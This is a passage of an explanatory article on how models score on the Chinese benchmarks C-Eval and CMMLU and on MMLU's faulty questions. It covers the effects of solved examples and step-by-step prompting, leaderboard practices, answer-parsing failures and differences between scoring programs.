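Scores only partly followed model size. Among the models of known size, the two largest, Bloomz-mt and GLM-130B, were level in first place, but ChatGLM-6B beat both MOSS and LLaMA-65B in the zero-shot setting. The smaller instruction-tuned models all scored below 40%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim, common in early 2023, that a tuned model with around 10 billion parameters could match ChatGPT.

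ChatGLM-6B's lead over LLaMA-65B was 4.2 points, far more than the choice of questions would explain. ChatGLM-6B is a conversation-tuned model trained on Chinese and English, while LLaMA-65B is a base model trained on little Chinese. With five solved examples in the prompt, ChatGLM-6B fell by 4.4 points and LLaMA-65B rose by 4.1, which put the larger model 4.3 points ahead. Any claim about which model is better at Chinese therefore depends on the prompt.

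The same reversal appears on the validation questions, but with smaller gaps. ChatGLM-6B led 39.7% to 38.6% without examples and trailed 37.1% to 39.8% with them. With only 1,346 questions, either gap could be due to chance.

### Solved examples in three suites

Zeng was the first of the three teams to report that solved examples can lower a model's score, but the evidence was thin. The published few-shot scores cover only the eight entrance-exam subjects. With five examples, six of the seven models did worse, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, and the smallest BLOOMZ model did slightly better. Zeng writes that ChatGLM-6B's score fell in all eight subjects, but the accompanying table shows it rising in three and its average falling only from 33.3% to 32.9%.

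Two of the other declines are also doubtful. GPT-3.5-turbo's average fell by 1.5 points, and chemistry accounts for one point of that. All the chemistry scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests the test had 50 questions, so the drop from 44% to 36% would be four questions. MOSS fell from 28.4% to 6.4% in geography. Guessing would score much higher than that, so most likely MOSS's replies no longer contained an answer that the scoring program recognised. Excluding geography and biology, MOSS did slightly better with examples than without.

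C-Eval offers much stronger evidence, with 52 subjects and larger changes. Five examples raised the scores of six models by 2.3 to 5.3 points and lowered the scores of the other five by 2.0 to 5.3 points. For comparison, the team shuffled the answer options five times for ChatGPT and ChatGLM-6B, and the standard deviation of each model's average score was less than a point.

All five models that got worse had gone through instruction tuning. The most informative comparison is between Chinese-LLaMA-13B and Chinese-Alpaca-13B, which is the same model with instruction tuning added. The tuned model scored 1.3 points higher than the untuned one without examples and 6.6 points lower with them. But instruction tuning alone can't be the cause, because GPT-4, ChatGPT and both Claude models are also instruction-tuned and all four improved.

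Li and colleagues tested models on CMMLU with zero to five examples. The first example helped base models and hurt tuned ones. Further examples generally continued to help the base models, with some fluctuation. The tuned models showed no consistent trend, though they might be expected to get worse with each additional example if examples simply confused them.

The next table compares four of the models tested on both C-Eval and CMMLU with zero and with five examples. The CMMLU figures come from the models' written answers and cover only the questions without negation words, about nine tenths of the test.

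| Model | C-Eval, zero-shot | C-Eval, five-shot | CMMLU, zero-shot | CMMLU, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| ChatGPT | 51.0 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.7 | 38.8 | 36.5 | 40.2 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 38.9 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 38.0 |

The changes are in the same direction and nearly the same size on both suites, and ChatGLM-6B and LLaMA-65B swap places on both. The effect therefore seems to depend on the models and not on which team runs the test.

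### Why examples might hurt, and how to find out

Zeng suggests that examples confuse models that have had extensive tuning. Li and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that the examples make the prompt unlike the requests in the tuning data. Huang and colleagues propose that the models that got worse were tuned on few or no solved examples. If so, their developers improved responses to plain requests but weakened the models' ability to learn from a prompt.

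This last version fits the results best because it allows for tuned models that improve when given examples. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude would improve in this way if their developers had included prompts with examples in the tuning data. OpenAI and Anthropic had not said whether they did, so the explanation, which was devised to fit the results, has not yet been tested.

Researchers could test this by tuning two copies of one base model, one on plain requests and the other on the same requests with solved examples before some of them. If Huang and colleagues are right, adding five examples to the prompt should lower the first copy's score but not the second's. Researchers could also replace the examples with unrelated text of the same length to check whether long prompts alone lower scores.

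The experiment would also need to score each model by letter probabilities as well as by its written answers, since a failure to extract answers can be mistaken for a loss of knowledge. C-Eval's subject table gives ChatGLM-6B five-shot scores of 3.5% in advanced mathematics, 4.2% in high-school mathematics and 3.4% in middle-school mathematics. Guessing would score about 25% on a four-option test, so ignorance alone can't plausibly explain these results. Most of the replies probably contained no recognisable letter, although Huang and colleagues report that their search rules found an answer in nearly all cases. The subject scores average 30.1%, but the main results give 34.5%, so the two tables may come from different runs. LLaMA-65B scores higher than either figure, but C-Eval alone can't show how much of ChatGLM-6B's decline was real.

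The CMMLU results suggest that much of it was. ChatGLM-6B scored about 37% five-shot on CMMLU whether Li and colleagues used letter probabilities or written answers. Letter probabilities always yield an answer, so the similar scores mean that unrecognised replies can't have lowered the written score by much.

Some of the gains among base models, including LLaMA-65B's 4.1 points, may also come from losing fewer answers to bad formatting, since examples show a model how to write its answer. In the instructions published with the data, the C-Eval team warns that an untuned model may not give a well-formatted answer without examples, and recommends comparing the probabilities of the four letters in that case.

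In the 17 May 2023 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues defended five-shot testing as a measure of a model's potential, since light tuning can later teach a base model to follow instructions. The five-shot score is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer looking for a model to build on. The zero-shot score is closer to how someone choosing a finished chatbot will use it, since they will mostly type questions without examples.

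### A leaderboard of mixed results

Because the test answers are private, developers run their models themselves and upload a file with one answer letter per question. According to C-Eval's submission page, the website returns the overall accuracy and a score for each subject. A user can submit up to five times a day, and a result becomes public only if the user fills out a separate form.

This arrangement lets companies test models that nobody else can access, but it also lets them try many versions and publish the best one. The frequent feedback also makes the answers less secret, because a user who changes one answer per subject and resubmits can tell from the subject scores which changes were right.

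The team's *Leaderboard* page, with entries up to 19 July 2023, uses an asterisk to mark the models that the team tested itself. All other results come from users, who could choose between zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Where the team had tried both, it listed the higher average. The ranking therefore compares some models prompted with examples to others prompted without them. The gap between ChatGPT and GLM-130B is 7.0 points zero-shot and 14.1 points five-shot, but 10.4 on the leaderboard, which uses ChatGPT's five-shot score and GLM-130B's zero-shot score. ChatGLM-6B and LLaMA-65B, each in its better setting, are nearly tied at 38.9% and 38.8%.

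By July, a user had submitted a score of 71.1% for the Chinese model ChatGLM2, higher than the team's 68.7% for GPT-4. It is unclear how comparable such results are. The smaller ChatGLM2-6B has a submitted score of 51.7%, but Huang and colleagues measured 45.9% when they ran a model of that name zero-shot. This 5.8-point difference is more than twice ChatGLM2's lead over GPT-4. Solved examples in the prompt probably do not explain it, since they slightly lowered ChatGLM2-6B's scores on CMMLU. The submitter may have used a different prompt, scoring method or version of the model.

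Huang and colleagues wanted C-Eval to help developers find their models' weaknesses from the subject scores, more than to rank models. They advise against doing this with the validation set, which has fewer than 30 questions per subject on average. They also call C-Eval "far from perfect" and list what it leaves out, including safety, bias, robustness and the use of outside software.

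## CMMLU: general and China-specific knowledge (2023)

CMMLU appeared a few weeks after C-Eval. It covers 67 subjects, 15 of which test knowledge particular to China. The best Chinese model, Baichuan2-13B, came within 3 points of GPT-4 on those 15 subjects but trailed it by 17 points in STEM. GPT-4 averaged about 70% but scored only about 50% on questions that ask which of several numbered statements are true. Asking models to reason step by step rarely raised their averages on CMMLU or C-Eval in 2023, although it helps models that have since been trained to reason.

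### From food culture to actuarial science

Li and colleagues sort the subjects into STEM (17), humanities (13), social science (22) and other (15). Five are at primary-school level, 10 at secondary level, 23 at college level and 29 at professional level. More than ten cover parts of daily life that rarely appear in standard exams, such as Chinese food culture and Chinese driving rules.

The 15 China-specific subjects are spread across these groups and contain 2,572 questions, or 22% of the test. Some, such as ancient Chinese and traditional Chinese medicine, have no counterpart in most other countries. Others, such as driving rules, exist elsewhere, but the correct answers can differ. One China-specific question is which of Confucius's disciples was good at business (Zigong). A general one is why an oil tanker truck trails an iron chain along the road (to conduct static electricity into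 the ground).

Four paid annotators gathered the questions from free sources in about 250 hours. To avoid text that models had already trained on, they looked for mock exams, quiz-show questions and material that was not openly available. Over 80% of the questions came from PDF files. Unlike the C-Eval team, Li and colleagues published all the answers, which makes testing easier but contamination more likely.

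The paper gives the total number of questions as 11,528 in the text and 11,582 in the tables. The first figure probably has two digits swapped, since the subject counts add up to 11,582. EvalScope's *C-MMLU*, a documentation page for a model-testing toolkit, also lists 11,582 test questions, with the same count for each subject. Adding the five solved examples per subject brings the full collection to 11,917.

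Li and colleagues checked a random 5% of the questions in each subject and estimated that about 2% of the suite, or about 230 questions, is faulty because the right answer is missing or the key is wrong. The sample had roughly 580 questions, so about 12 must have been faulty, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.6%. Li and colleagues argue that such a rate doesn't compromise the results, since most models scored below 60%. The argument is weaker now that a base model can score 90.8%, as reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), because faulty questions could account for about a fifth of its errors.

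### Points per doubling

The table gives five-shot accuracy in per cent for ten of the models. All except GPT-4 and ChatGPT are base models, and the averages weight subjects equally.

| Model | Parameters | STEM | China-specific | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 65.2 | 66.1 | 71.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 13 billion | 48.4 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Baichuan-13B | 13 billion | 42.4 | 56.6 | 55.8 |
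| ChatGPT | undisclosed | 47.8 | 50.7 | 55.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 44.1 | 48.0 | 53.2 |
| InternLM-7B | 7 billion | 41.7 | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| Baichuan-7B | 7 billion | 35.3 | 44.1 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 34.5 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 33.0 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 30.0 | 30.1 | 33.0 |

Within each family, larger models scored higher. Li and colleagues also conclude that extra size brings diminishing returns above 13 billion parameters. But the steps they compare are of very different lengths, since going from 7 to 13 billion is less than one doubling and going from 13 to 70 billion is almost two and a half. The gains are easier to compare when divided by the number of doublings:

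points per doubling = (new score − old score) / log₂(new size / old size)

For LLaMA2, the first step gives 5.3 / 0.89, or about 5.9 points per doubling, and the second gives 15.0 / 2.43, or about 6.2. These rates differ by much less than the uncertainty of the scores, so they show no sign of a decline.

Gains in the older LLaMA family are less regular. Li and colleagues report a gain of about 5 points from 7 to 13 billion parameters, or 5.6 per doubling. The gain per doubling falls to 2.0 between 13 and 30 billion, then rises to 5.5 between 30 and 65 billion. Baichuan gained 11.4 points from 7 to 13 billion, or 12.8 per doubling, but the larger model also trained on 0.2 trillion more tokens, and two model sizes are too few to show whether returns diminish.

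The claim holds if we measure the gain per added parameter. LLaMA2 gained 0.88 points per extra billion parameters in the first step and 0.26 in the second. This drop matters to someone paying to run the model, since cost rises with the number of parameters. It doesn't mean that the benefit of, say, doubling a model's size had begun to shrink.

Some subjects did not follow the average. In college education, primary-school general knowledge, human sexuality and public relations, LLaMA2's 7- and 13-billion-parameter models scored about the same, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored much higher. Li and colleagues decline to call this an emergent ability. These subjects have between 107 and 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, and among 67 subjects a few are likely to show little or no gain between the two smaller models by chance.

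### Training data at equal size

Scores differed almost as much between models of the same size as between small and large models. InternLM-7B scored 19 points higher than LLaMA2-7B, while a tenfold increase in size raised LLaMA2's score by 20 points. Chinese developers trained InternLM and Baichuan with Chinese in mind.

Successive versions of the same model family allow closer comparisons. Baichuan2-13B scored 6.1 points higher than Baichuan-13B after training on nearly twice as much data. LLaMA2-13B scored 7.0 points higher than LLaMA-13B, with more training data and a different mix of text. Each gain was roughly as large as the gain from doubling model size in LLaMA2, which was about 6 points. The developers also made other changes, so the gains can't be credited entirely to more data.

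Baichuan2-13B beat LLaMA2-70B, a model more than five times as large, by 8.7 points. Its lead was 15.5 points on the China-specific subjects but only 4.3 in STEM, as one would expect if the lead came mainly from Chinese training text.

Adding Chinese later helped much less. Chinese-LLaMA-13B, which is LLaMA-13B with a larger Chinese vocabulary and further training on Chinese text, scored 32.6%, against 31.2% for the original. Another 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, tuned on instructions in 52 languages, scored 31.9%. Li and colleagues count both results as improvements, but the second gain is small enough to be due to chance, and both models scored more than 20 points below Baichuan-13B.

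### Where Baichuan2 caught up with GPT-4

GPT-4 led Baichuan2-13B by 9.0 points overall, 2.6 on the China-specific subjects and 16.9 in STEM. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the instruction-tuned version of Baichuan2-13B, subject by subject and without solved examples. Baichuan2 scored higher in eight subjects, six of them China-specific. The other two, arts and philosophy, contain a lot of Chinese material.

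Results for single subjects are less reliable than this pattern. In high-school politics, Baichuan2 led by 9.8 points without examples but by only 2.1 with five. Its lead in Chinese literature was steadier, at 7.9 points without examples and 9.9 with five.

GPT-4 scored lower on the China-specific subjects than on the suite as a whole, and Li and colleagues suggest that information about China is missing from multilingual training data or inconsistent within it. The subject scores suggest a narrower weakness in Chinese language and literature. With five examples, GPT-4 got 40.9% in ancient Chinese, 47.5% in Chinese literature, 58.7% in primary-school Chinese and 62.1% in modern Chinese, an average of 52.3%. It averaged 71.1% on the other eleven China-specific subjects, the same as its score on the whole suite, with 88.5% on Chinese driving rules and 80.4% on Chinese foreign policy.

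GPT-4 therefore scored unusually low on Chinese language and literature, but not on Chinese institutions. The tuned Baichuan2-13B, a model built for Chinese, also did worse on the same four language subjects, averaging 50.5% compared with 64.8% on the other eleven. This agrees with the low scores in high-school Chinese on C-Eval.

Li and colleagues attribute low STEM scores to the complex reasoning these subjects require. That can explain only part of GPT-4's lead over Baichuan2. GPT-4 led by 27 points in high-school physics, but also by 19 in anatomy, which is mostly recall, and its largest STEM lead was 32 points, in machine learning. On C-Eval, too, some of the widest STEM gaps between ChatGPT and GLM-130B were in computing subjects with a lot of factual content.

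CMMLU scores may also reflect general ability more than knowledge of China. Across six models, they correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores on five English tests, including tests of school mathematics and programming. But the models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and models that differ so much in ability would rank similarly on almost any two tests. All six were LLaMA or OpenAI models, so the comparison leaves out Chinese models, which are the most likely to do better on CMMLU than their English scores suggest.

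### Questions with "not"

About 10.7% of the questions contain a negation word. Huang and colleagues give an example from C-Eval's clinical medicine questions, in which a 65-year-old man has been in a coma for ten hours and the model must choose the treatment that is not appropriate. The answer is high-concentration oxygen. A model that overlooks the "not" will probably pick one of the three suitable treatments.

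The table gives accuracy in per cent on CMMLU questions with and without negation words, based on the models' written answers.

| Model | With, zero-shot | Without, zero-shot | With, five-shot | Without, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| ChatGPT | 52.3 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 59.5 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Baichuan-13B | 47.8 | 55.5 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
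| ChatGLM2-6B | 51.2 | 51.9 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 34.0 | 41.6 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 24.2 | 37.3 | 30.3 | 39.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 22.9 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 40.2 |

With about 1,240 negated questions, a gap of less than 3 points could be due to chance. By that standard, GPT-4, ChatGPT, Baichuan2-13B and ChatGLM2-6B had no clear problem with negation. The older Baichuan and ChatGLM models did have one, so Li and colleagues conclude that better training can remove the weakness. Instruction tuning also narrowed LLaMA2-13B's five-shot gap from 9.2 to 4.3 points.

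LLaMA-65B's gap fell from 13.6 to 3.1 points when the prompt included five solved examples from the same subject. Part of the zero-shot gap probably came from the way this base model responded to the prompt, for instance by writing replies that the scoring program could not parse, because five examples are unlikely to teach a model what "not" means.

### Which of the numbered statements are true?

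Chinese exams often list several numbered statements and ask which are correct. In one high-school geography question, the model must choose the true statements about the horizontal pressure-gradient force:

1. It is the direct cause of wind.
2. It is the pressure that the atmosphere exerts at sea level.
3. It acts at right angles to the isobars, the lines that join places of equal pressure.
4. It points from high pressure to low pressure.

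The options are A (1, 2, 3 and 4), B (2, 3 and 4), C (1, 3 and 4) and D (1, 2 and 3). Statement 2 is false because it describes air pressure itself, whereas the force comes from differences in pressure between places. The other three are true, so the answer is C.

The amount of knowledge needed depends on how the options combine the statements. Here, a model that can identify only statement 2 as false can still answer correctly, since every option except C includes it. A model that can identify the other three as true, but can't determine whether statement 2 is, can rule out only B and D and has to guess between A and C.

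Without solved examples, GPT-4 scored 51.1% on such questions and 69.7% on the rest, a gap of 18.6 points that narrowed only to 18.3 with five examples. ChatGPT's zero-shot accuracy was 34.9% on such questions and 53.9% on the rest. LLaMA2-70B fell from 49.9% to 25.4%, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues report drops of 10 to 20 points, but their figures include drops of up to 26.

They also state that these questions make up 10.8% of the suite, which does not fit their results. All 17 published accuracies for this type match a whole number of correct answers out of 264, which would be 2.3% of the suite. GPT-4's scores suggest the same share. Its overall accuracy, calculated from its scores on questions with and without negation, is about 69.3%. The weighted average of its scores on numbered and other questions equals that figure only if about 2.3% of the questions are numbered.

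GPT-4's score on the 264 numbered questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 18.6-point drop is far too large to be chance. But these questions make up only 2.3% of the benchmark, so the drop lowers the average by just 0.4 points. The comparison also doesn't hold the subject constant, so some of the drop may arise because numbered questions are more common in difficult subjects.

### Step-by-step prompting in 2023

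Li and colleagues tried step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, with three models on questions with numbered statements, where a model could check each statement before choosing an answer. ChatGLM2-6B's score rose from 28.8% to 36.7%, and BatGPT-15B's rose from 30.7% to 33.0%, a gain of only six questions. The tuned Baichuan2-13B's score fell from 47.7% to 35.6%.

Both teams also tested the method on their full benchmarks. For CMMLU, Li and colleagues asked models to analyse each question step by step instead of answering directly, and included no solved examples. For C-Eval, Huang and colleagues included five examples with worked explanations, which GPT-4 drafted and the team corrected. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

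| Suite | Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | GPT-4 | 68.7 | 68.3 | −0.4 |
| C-Eval | ChatGPT | 54.4 | 50.0 | −4.4 |
| C-Eval | Claude-v1.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 0.0 |
| C-Eval | Claude-instant-v1.0 | 45.9 | 44.5 | −1.4 |
| C-Eval | GLM-130B | 40.3 | 28.8 | −11.5 |
| C-Eval | LLaMA-65B | 38.8 | 30.3 | −8.5 |
| C-Eval | ChatGLM-6B | 34.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| C-Eval | Chinese-LLaMA-13B | 33.3 | 25.4 | −7.9 |
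| C-Eval | MOSS | 31.1 | 31.2 | +0.1 |
| CMMLU | Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 58.8 | 52.8 | −6.0 |
| CMMLU | InternLM-Chat-20B | 53.5 | 43.3 | −10.2 |
| CMMLU | ChatGPT | 53.1 | 52.7 | −0.4 |
| CMMLU | Xverse-13B-Chat | 53.0 | 39.3 | −13.7 |
| CMMLU | ChatGLM2-6B | 49.6 | 49.3 | −0.3 |
| CMMLU | BatGPT-15B | 45.3 | 42.9 | −2.4 |
| CMMLU | ChatGLM-6B | 40.4 | 36.0 | −4.4 |

Only MOSS improved, by a tenth of a point. Huang and colleagues left out Bloomz-mt and Chinese-Alpaca-13B, which often failed to produce valid reasoning or a final answer.

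They point to larger gains in single subjects. GPT-4 rose from 50.6% to 60.2% in college physics and from 53.6% to 62.0% in probability and statistics, but fell from 69.1% to 61.1% in high-school physics. It answered 17 more questions correctly in college physics and 14 fewer in high-school physics, a net gain of three out of about 350. Across the eight Hard subjects, it gained 1.9 points. Writing out the steps may have helped GPT-4 a little with calculation, but the college physics result alone exaggerates the benefit.

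ChatGLM-6B's gains are even harder to interpret. Its score rose from 20.2% to 41.0% in middle-school physics and from 3.5% to 23.1% in advanced mathematics. The 3.5% probably reflects unreadable replies, and 23.1% is no better than guessing, so in mathematics the longer replies probably made the model's answers easier to read without improving its reasoning.

### Answers the program could not read

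The same problem lowered the step-by-step scores on CMMLU. Li and colleagues read the outputs and found that the program had marked responses wrong when models reasoned to an answer but gave its content without the letter, or put the letter in a sentence that the search rules did not recognise.

Xverse-13B-Chat was the clearest case. With step-by-step prompting, the share of its replies that the program couldn't read rose by 19.8 percentage points, from about 0.9% to 20.7%. Its score of 39.3% therefore came from the remaining 79.3% of replies. Its accuracy on readable replies was about 49.5% with step-by-step prompting and 53.4% with direct answers. If the unread replies were right as often as the others, step-by-step prompting lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, not 13.7.

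A poor fit between the rules and the models' replies may also explain part of the other losses. Li and colleagues based the rules on replies from ChatGPT and ChatGLM, and ChatGPT lost less than half a point, as did ChatGLM2-6B. But ChatGLM-6B lost 4.4 points, so poor fit can't be the only cause.

Huang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Many exam subjects need little reasoning, so extra steps mostly add chances for error, and some models were not tuned on step-by-step solutions. The second explanation would account for the large drops of LLaMA-65B and GLM-130B.

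Later work supports the first explanation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran 14 models on 20 English datasets. They adjusted the scoring program to each model so that it missed few answers. In the published comparisons, step-by-step prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

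Sprague and colleagues found that writing out the steps mainly helps a model do the calculation after it has set up a problem. Few of CMMLU's 67 subjects consist mostly of calculation, so even a large benefit in those subjects would barely change the average score.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their steps without a prompt that asks for them. Qwen3, a family of such models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can answer with this reasoning switched on or off. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives C-Eval scores for eight sizes in both modes:

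| Total parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 86.1 | 89.6 | +3.5 |
| 32 billion | 83.3 | 87.3 | +4.0 |
| 30 billion | 82.9 | 86.6 | +3.7 |
| 14 billion | 81.0 | 86.2 | +5.2 |
| 8 billion | 77.9 | 83.4 | +5.5 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 77.5 | +5.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 61.0 | 68.1 | +7.1 |
| 0.6 billion | 42.6 | 50.4 | +7.8 |

All eight models improved, a clear change from 2023. The smallest model gained the most points, but the largest model's error rate fell by a larger proportion, about 25% against 14%. These gains are small compared with those in competition mathematics, where the largest model's score rose from 40.1% to 85.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That fits the finding that reasoning helps most with calculation, though Yang and colleagues do not break the C-Eval scores down by subject.

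The gains may understate the value of reasoning, because the largest model was probably writing out some working even with reasoning switched off. In that mode it still solved 91.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The 2023 tests made a larger contrast by comparing written steps with an immediate answer.

By default, EvalScope now prompts models to reason step by step on CMMLU and to put the answer letter on the last line in a fixed format, which makes unparseable replies less likely. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those in the 2023 tables, which mostly came from models answering without reasoning first.

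## Wrong answer keys, question format and scoring code in MMLU

MMLU scores can mislead for reasons largely unrelated to what a model knows. About 6.5% of the questions are faulty, one of the largest subjects has an awkward answer format, and switching scoring programs can reverse the ranking of two models. These problems matter most when models have similar scores or were scored with different programs.

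### Two stories in one question

Moral Scenarios has 895 questions, more than any other subject except Professional Law. Each question gives two short first-person stories and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. In one question, one narrator wears a fake moustache to a costume party, and the other waters a neighbour's lawn once a week because the neighbour has paid for the whole summer. The options, A to D, are "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong", "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong", and the answer is D because neither act is wrong.

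GPT-3 scored near chance on MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject in 2020, and many later models did no better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* page lists 77 open models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. The best scored 63.1%, but 59 scored 27.7% or less, which is not clearly better than guessing. WizardLM-70B scored 29.8% and a Pythia model with a thousandth as many parameters scored 26.7%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

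Morris (2023), in *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think it Measures*, split each question into two yes-or-no questions with one story each. Accuracy was "37% better", but it is unclear from the text whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. Some gain is inevitable, because the chance score rises from 25% to 50% and judging one story correctly is easier than judging two. If a model judges each story correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability q². If q is 73%, q² is 53%, so the single-story score is 37% higher in relative terms even if the original format causes no problem. A gain of 37 percentage points would need another explanation, since q − q² is never more than 25 points.

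The comparisons between models are better evidence. On the original questions, Llama-2-70B did no better than the much smaller Vicuna-13B, but on single stories it narrowly beat GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the models with 13 billion parameters, Stable-Platypus2 did best on the original questions and Firefly-Ziya-13B did worst, scoring below chance, but Firefly-Ziya was slightly ahead on single stories. If the original questions mainly measured moral judgement, the two formats should have ranked these models similarly. However, the 13-billion-parameter models all had similar single-story scores, which could also happen if they gave the same answer to most stories.

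Morris then tried to isolate the cause by keeping both stories in one question but having GPT-3.5-turbo and Vicuna-13B answer with a short statement about each story instead of a letter. GPT-3.5-turbo matched its single-story accuracy, and Vicuna regained 63% of the accuracy it had lost. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning two judgements into the right letter. Morris calls the work exploratory and warns that the sample was small.

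Morris wrote in a later comment that the difference disappears with GPT-4, but afterwards found a large gap in Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. Most of the gap disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, but a moderate gap remained with reasoning off.

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from Moral Scenarios and Professional Law that models were "notably poor at modeling human (dis)approval". Morris's results weaken the evidence from Moral Scenarios, since a model that judges each story well can still score near chance if it can't match its judgements to an answer letter. Morris did not test GPT-3, so the results don't show that it had good moral judgement.

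Moral Scenarios makes up 6.4% of MMLU's pooled average, so its format also affects the overall score. A model that improves from 25% to 90% on this subject gains 4.1 points overall, and some of that gain may come from learning to handle an unusual set of options.

### Checking 5,700 questions by hand

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts looked for each question's original source, compared the source's answer with MMLU's and made their own judgement. The checked questions form a dataset called MMLU-Redux. The table gives the estimated share of all MMLU questions with each fault, weighted by subject size.

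| Fault | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47 |
| Unclear options | 0.44 |
| No correct option | 0.62 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42 |
| All faults | 6.49 |

Many of the faults are copying errors. In College Chemistry, part of a question sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. One Econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In Moral Scenarios, the experts found three unclear questions and no wrong keys, so wrong keys can't explain the low scores there.

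Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100 sampled, including 33 with the wrong answer in the key. In one question, the answer marked correct for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. But Virology has only 166 questions, so it contributes about a tenth of MMLU's faults. Professional Law contributes about 30%, because it has 1,534 questions and 18 of the 100 sampled were faulty. In 11 of those 18, more than one option was correct. The overall fault rate of 6.49% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, mainly because so few of the Professional Law questions were sampled.

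Some of the classification depends on judgement. When three annotators checked the same questions, they agreed almost perfectly on Formal Logic but less well on Virology and Human Sexuality. Gema and colleagues also tried using language models to find the faults. Claude 3 Opus with retrieved web passages had the highest detection rate, 84%, but it also flagged many sound questions.

### The highest score a perfect model could get

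A model that always knows the truth loses every question with a wrong key. If no option is correct, it has to guess and matches the key a quarter of the time. If two are correct, it matches the key half the time. The effect of unclear questions is harder to estimate, so let x be the share of them that it loses, from 0 if it always works out what the question means to 0.75 if it has to guess. Its expected loss, in percentage points, is

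1.42 + 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 1.54 + x × 2.91

This gives a loss of 2.7 to 4.8 points and a ceiling between about 95% and 97%. The ceiling would be as low as 93.5% only if the model lost the point on every faulty question. A model can score above the ceiling only by luck or by giving the key's wrong answers.

The same calculation for Virology gives a ceiling between 50% and 62%. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored 55% to 60% on the whole subject and 86% to 93% on its sound questions. They had therefore roughly reached the ceiling, so their scores on the whole subject were a poor measure of which model was best at virology.

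### Rankings after correction

Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank after removing the faulty questions. In Virology, they report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first, but the 16th place comes from Stanford's full leaderboard and the first place from a list of only ten models. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to joint first. The corrected test has 43 Virology questions, and the four models tied for first each answered only one more correctly than the three tied for fifth. The correction shows that the original ranking was unreliable, but 43 questions are too few to establish a better one.

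GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality fell from 91% to 43% after correction, a drop that removing questions can't explain. At 91%, it had missed about 12 of the subject's 131 questions. Even if all 12 were among the 83 sound questions in the sample, it would still have scored 86% on those. Removing questions can't explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's rise from 37% to 94% either. The scores before and after correction probably come from different runs or scoring rules, and refusals to answer questions about sex may also have affected them.

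In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key. A simpler explanation is that most of the faults in these two subjects are extra correct options, so the answer in the key is still a reasonable choice.

### Three scoring programs, eight models

In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores on Hugging Face's leaderboard were far below those in Meta's paper. To find out why, Hugging Face tested eight base models on MMLU with three evaluation programs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

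| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The original MMLU code picks the most probable letter, while Stanford's HELM requires the model to write the letter. The Harness, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, at that time compared the full options. This method raises the scores of weak base models and lowers those of strong ones, so it cut the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 38 points to 19. It also put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B.

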